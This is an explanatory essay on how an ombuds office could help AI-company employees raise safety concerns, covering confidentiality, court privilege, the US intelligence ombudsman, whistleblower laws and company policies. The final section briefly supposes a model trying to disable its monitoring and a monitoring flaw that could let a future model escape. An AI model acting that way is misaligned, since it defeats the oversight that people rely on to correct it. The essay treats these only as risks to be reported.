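Suppose an engineer at an AI company believes that a manager left an unfavourable test result out of a safety report. The engineer phones the ombuds, because an email would leave a record on the company's servers. Before hearing any details, the ombuds explains the promise of confidentiality and its exception, and adds that this conversation does not count as telling the company. Under the University of California's declaration of best practices, its ombuds offices have no authority to receive notice on the university's behalf.

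They then discuss what the engineer saw and what could explain it. The engineer could ask the manager directly, file a formal report, go to a regulator or do nothing. Many cases end here, because the visitor mainly wanted to know their options.

If the engineer agrees, the ombuds can approach someone with the power to fix the problem. The ombuds might ask the head of safety whether the report includes every test, without naming the engineer. The head of safety may restore the missing result, or explain that the test was faulty. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the ombuds can help the engineer find the right formal channel but will not file the complaint.

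Afterwards the ombuds destroys any notes. The ombuds office at the University of California, Santa Cruz, promises in its *Standards of Practice* to keep no permanent records about visitors. An ombuds can still tell the board about a pattern, such as complaints from people in three departments about missing test results.

### Trust from staff and from leaders

Staff won't come to an ombuds who might expose them, and leaders won't act on a warning from an ombuds they consider careless or hostile. Staff's trust in the ombuds raises *s* in the chain from problem to correction, and leaders' trust raises *a*.

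An ombuds who gains the trust of managers can lose the trust of staff, and vice versa. Frequent lunches with the chief executive may help the ombuds get quick answers, but staff who see them together may wonder what they discuss. If the ombuds openly criticises management instead, staff may be reassured, but managers may then treat every question as an accusation.

Protecting a source also makes a warning less convincing. To hide who spoke, the ombuds has to remove details, which leaves leaders with less to check. On a small team, even a vague warning can reveal its source, and so can a request for attestation. The ombuds could wait for similar complaints from other teams, but the problem would continue in the meantime.

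Clear rules can reduce this conflict. The International Ombudsman Association, in its *IOA Best Practices*, asks organisations to give the office a charter and explain its role to everyone affected before it opens. Leaders then know in advance that the ombuds will refuse to name people, so a refusal is less likely to look like disloyalty.

### Evidence on use and effects

People do use internal channels. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* cites data from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the matter internally. All of them eventually went to the regulator, so the figure shows where employees start but doesn't measure how often internal channels work.

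Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC (2025), surveyed 134 companies, which reported receiving 8,095 whistleblower disclosures in a year, an average of about 60 each. The companies supplied the figures themselves, and a high number could mean either many problems or staff who trust the reporting system.

Stubben and Welch (2020) found that, among many US companies, those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. This suggests that a busy hotline can be a good sign. However, well-run companies may both earn more trust from staff and break fewer rules, so the reports may not have caused the difference.

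All three sets of figures concern hotlines and formal disclosures, and the evidence on ombuds is weaker. An office that keeps no records can count its visitors, but it can't show an outsider what happened to their concerns. It is also hard to find a comparison group of people who had the same problem but did not visit. Visitors' satisfaction is some evidence that an office is useful, but a visitor may feel better even if the risk that worried them has not changed.

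An AI company could test the effect of an ombuds office without identifying anyone. It could open the office in some divisions a year before others, then use anonymous surveys to compare how many employees in each group had kept a serious concern to themselves. This would measure candour better than safety, because serious failures are rare.

### Confidentiality in US courts

An ombuds can promise confidentiality, but a court may order them to disclose what they were told. US courts recognise a privilege for conversations with lawyers, and federal courts recognise one for conversations with psychotherapists. Courts have not generally given organisational ombuds the same protection.

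The best-known case is *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas*, in which a manager who had lost his job at the aircraft maker sued for age discrimination and asked for the ombudsman's documents. A federal trial court had protected the confidentiality of the company's ombudsman in an earlier case, in 1991, but a federal appeals court ruled in *Carman* in 1997 that no ombudsman privilege applied. It said the company had not shown that ombudsmen resolved disputes better than other methods, or that employees would stop talking to them without a privilege. Such evidence is especially hard to collect because ombuds promise secrecy.

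The ombuds profession is seeking new laws instead. The International Ombuds Association reports that on 9 February 2026 the American Bar Association's House of Delegates unanimously urged states to enact an Organizational Ombuds Practices Act. Even if states pass it, an AI employee who sued under a future federal whistleblower law could not count on a state's protection for ombuds, because federal courts normally apply federal privilege rules to federal claims.

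A company can promise in the ombuds's charter never to call the ombuds as a witness, but that promise can't bind a prosecutor or an injured member of the public who sues. The ombuds should therefore tell visitors that the conversation is confidential within the company but might not be in court.

### The US intelligence ombudsman

US intelligence has an ombudsperson who handles complaints that someone has slanted analysis for political reasons. An AI company might need a post much like this one, because its safety researchers also write judgements that powerful people may want to change. The intelligence profession has also long argued over how close analysts should get to policymakers.

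Barry Zulauf took the post in 2018. He writes in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* that the director of national intelligence appointed him directly under the intelligence reform law of 2004. His job was to look into real or perceived violations of the law's standards for analysis. The role combines features of both kinds of ombudsperson, since he worked inside the organisation but could investigate and write findings.

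In 2020 analysts complained about the handling of intelligence on foreign threats to the presidential election. Zulauf reviewed the complaints and the IC Analytic Ombudsman's report, from January 2021, described altered methods and inconsistent definitions ("IC" stands for intelligence community). It criticised people on both sides of the dispute:

- Analysts working on China appeared to hold back findings because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies*.
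- John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, insisted on adding material about China. DCReport's *Internal Intelligence Community Report Names Grenell and Ratcliffe for ‘Politicalization’* quotes Zulauf's finding that analysts felt the result was "an outrageous misrepresentation of their analysis".

Zulauf criticised Ratcliffe, the head of his own organisation. Ratcliffe could not suppress the criticism because the report went to the Senate Intelligence Committee, which had asked for a review. An ombuds who could report only to Ratcliffe would have had to rely on him to pass the criticism on.

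The report's effects are harder to establish. It arrived two months after the election and two weeks before the administration left office, too late to correct what officials had told voters. Politicians could also quote only the half that supported their position. The Washington Times (2021) reports that Ratcliffe sent his own letter, which alleged "undue pressure" on analysts who held an alternative view about China.

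In March 2021 the intelligence agencies published a new assessment of the election, with a one-paragraph minority view that China had taken some steps against Trump's re-election. The Federalist, a conservative outlet, argued that the paragraph's unusual format was meant to play down Zulauf's findings. Others had already used his report against Trump's appointees. Zulauf's report did not end the dispute, but it gave Congress an impartial account of it.

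Having an ombuds also did not protect analysts from later leaders. Lawfare reports that Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, fired two senior analysts in May 2025 over an assessment of a Venezuelan gang. The CIA, now led by Ratcliffe, later retracted 19 finished intelligence products. An ombuds can record interference by leaders, but only someone with power over those leaders can prevent it.

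### From the "Right to Warn" to new laws

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. About half signed anonymously. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that the signatories also asked companies not to punish staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

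One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the law had offered him little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved legal conduct.

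California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bans retaliation against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. AI companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter.

The protection is narrow. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced how many people it covers. The final text protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to discover the same danger may therefore not be protected. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion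 in damage.

SB 53 might not protect an employee who takes a concern to an organisational ombuds. Inside the company, the law protects reports to someone with authority over the employee or with authority to investigate or correct the problem, and an ombuds has neither kind of authority. A company that appoints an ombuds should therefore extend its own ban on retaliation to anyone who visits the office.

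The leading federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, and it would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities and other AI violations. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. An employee who reasonably feared that a model could disable one hospital's computers might meet this test but not California's.

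The bill has gained supporters but made little progress as a standalone bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says 22 groups endorsed it, while LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows that it is still in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A draft of a wider AI law, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of the protections.

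Congress had not finished the defence bill by mid-November, so AI employees still lacked a federal whistleblower law of their own. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the version the full House had passed with one from a Senate committee. On 17 November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill without contested additions.

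### What AI companies offer staff

None of the three leading developers' public documents mentions a true ombudsperson. All three companies do have confidential channels.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Full policy on raising concerns | Rules on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | Google's general code of conduct |
| Anonymous channel | For misconduct and safety concerns | For breaches of its safety commitments | Yes, with technical protection for the reporter's identity |
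| Contract clauses that could deter safety disclosures, according to the company in 2025 | Limit only public disclosure | None | Limit only public disclosure |
| Ombudsperson | None announced | None announced | None announced |

*Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The survey listed an ombudsperson among the possible recipients of reports, but no company that answered the question chose that option. Google DeepMind said its staff could report to the board, an ethics officer, compliance, lawyers, human resources, an outside party or a regulator. It also said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives an outcome within 90.

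AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive among frontier companies. But under the policy, OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than reports of misconduct. Someone who reports misconduct should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team promises to say when its review has finished but sets no deadline. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

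In that review, the team checks whether the right people are making a decision with enough information. If they are, the team can close the matter even if the employee still thinks the decision is dangerous. This is reasonable for ordinary disagreements, since a compliance officer shouldn't overrule every technical judgement. But it leaves a gap when the employee complains that the right people have all the information and are ignoring it. The team can escalate such a case to the board's safety committee, but the employee has no stated right to insist on it.

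According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff can report harmful uses of the company's services through an emergency system, make safety suggestions in a general forum, and report possible breaches of its scaling policy through the anonymous channel. An employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak would have to use the forum, where colleagues may see who is complaining.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* gave all three companies average item scores just below 5 out of 10. OpenAI scored well on how easy its policy was to find but badly on how many kinds of people it protected, and the other two did the reverse. OpenAI has since revised its policy, so its score is out of date.

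Written policies can also differ from practice. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Meta reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff without giving a reason. A researcher with valuable shares may give that more weight than a written ban on retaliation.

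### What an AI company's ombuds would need

An ombuds who depends on the chief executive for next year's contract has the same reason to please management as an evaluator who hopes for another invitation. A nonrenewable term of about five years would remove that reason. The board should set the budget for the whole term, and the ombuds should own no shares in the company.

Only the board should be able to remove the ombuds, and it should have to give its reasons in writing. This gives the ombuds little protection if executives dominate the board, or if the directors deciding the case also have a duty to the company's investors. The company could require its most independent directors, such as those on a safety committee, to consent to the removal.

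The ombuds also needs a route outside the company, as Zulauf had to the Senate. If the board ignored a serious warning, the ombuds could take it to a named government office. The company would have to agree in advance that doing so would not breach any confidentiality agreement. Until a government office had enough technical staff, a private evaluator that doesn't depend on the company for access could fill this role.

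Staff need equally clear permission to talk to the ombuds. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as possible misconduct. It protects reports to government bodies but does not name outside safety researchers as protected recipients. That distinction can matter a great deal. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which covers the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, reports Balesni's claim that he lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. An employee who is unsure what they may tell an evaluator could ask an ombuds first.

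An ombuds with experience of workplace disputes may not understand why a monitoring failure is dangerous, so the office would need a technical adviser. The adviser would make the same promise of confidentiality and would not be on any team that staff might complain about.

### Whether informality would bury serious risks

An ombuds could make an AI company less safe. Suppose an employee reports that a model has tried to disable its monitoring. The ombuds speaks informally to a manager, who promises to look into it, but the company has no official notice and nobody has written anything down. If the ombuds leaves and two more people raise the same concern, the new ombuds won't know about the first report. The first employee may feel they have done their duty, as George Ball did when he argued against the Vietnam War.

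The usual defence is that many of these employees would otherwise tell nobody. An ombuds is also supposed to work alongside formal channels, and can help a frightened employee prepare a formal report. Whether this defence succeeds depends on where the visitors come from. Suppose *n* of them would otherwise have stayed silent and *d* would have used a formal channel. If a formal report gets a problem corrected with probability *p*, and a visit to the ombuds does so with a lower probability *q*, the office leads to more corrections when

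*n* × *q* > *d* × (*p* − *q*)

With invented values of 0.5 for *p* and 0.25 for *q*, the office helps as long as the number of people it attracts who would otherwise have stayed silent (*n*) exceeds the number it diverts from formal channels (*d*). If it attracts 30 and diverts 10, it adds five corrections. If it attracts 15 and diverts 25, it loses 2.5. A company could estimate *n* and *d* by having the ombuds ask every visitor what they would have done otherwise and keep only the totals.

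The average doesn't reflect the most serious cases, however, and the usual exception to confidentiality is too narrow for them. A flaw in monitoring that might let next year's model escape is serious but not obviously imminent, so an ombuds who followed the standard rule would have to stay silent if the visitor refused permission to disclose it. An AI company's ombuds should be able to tell the board's safety committee about any serious danger to the public while withholding the visitor's name. Some people on small teams would stay away because the details could identify them. To be fair to them, the ombuds would have to explain this exception before hearing a visitor's concerns.
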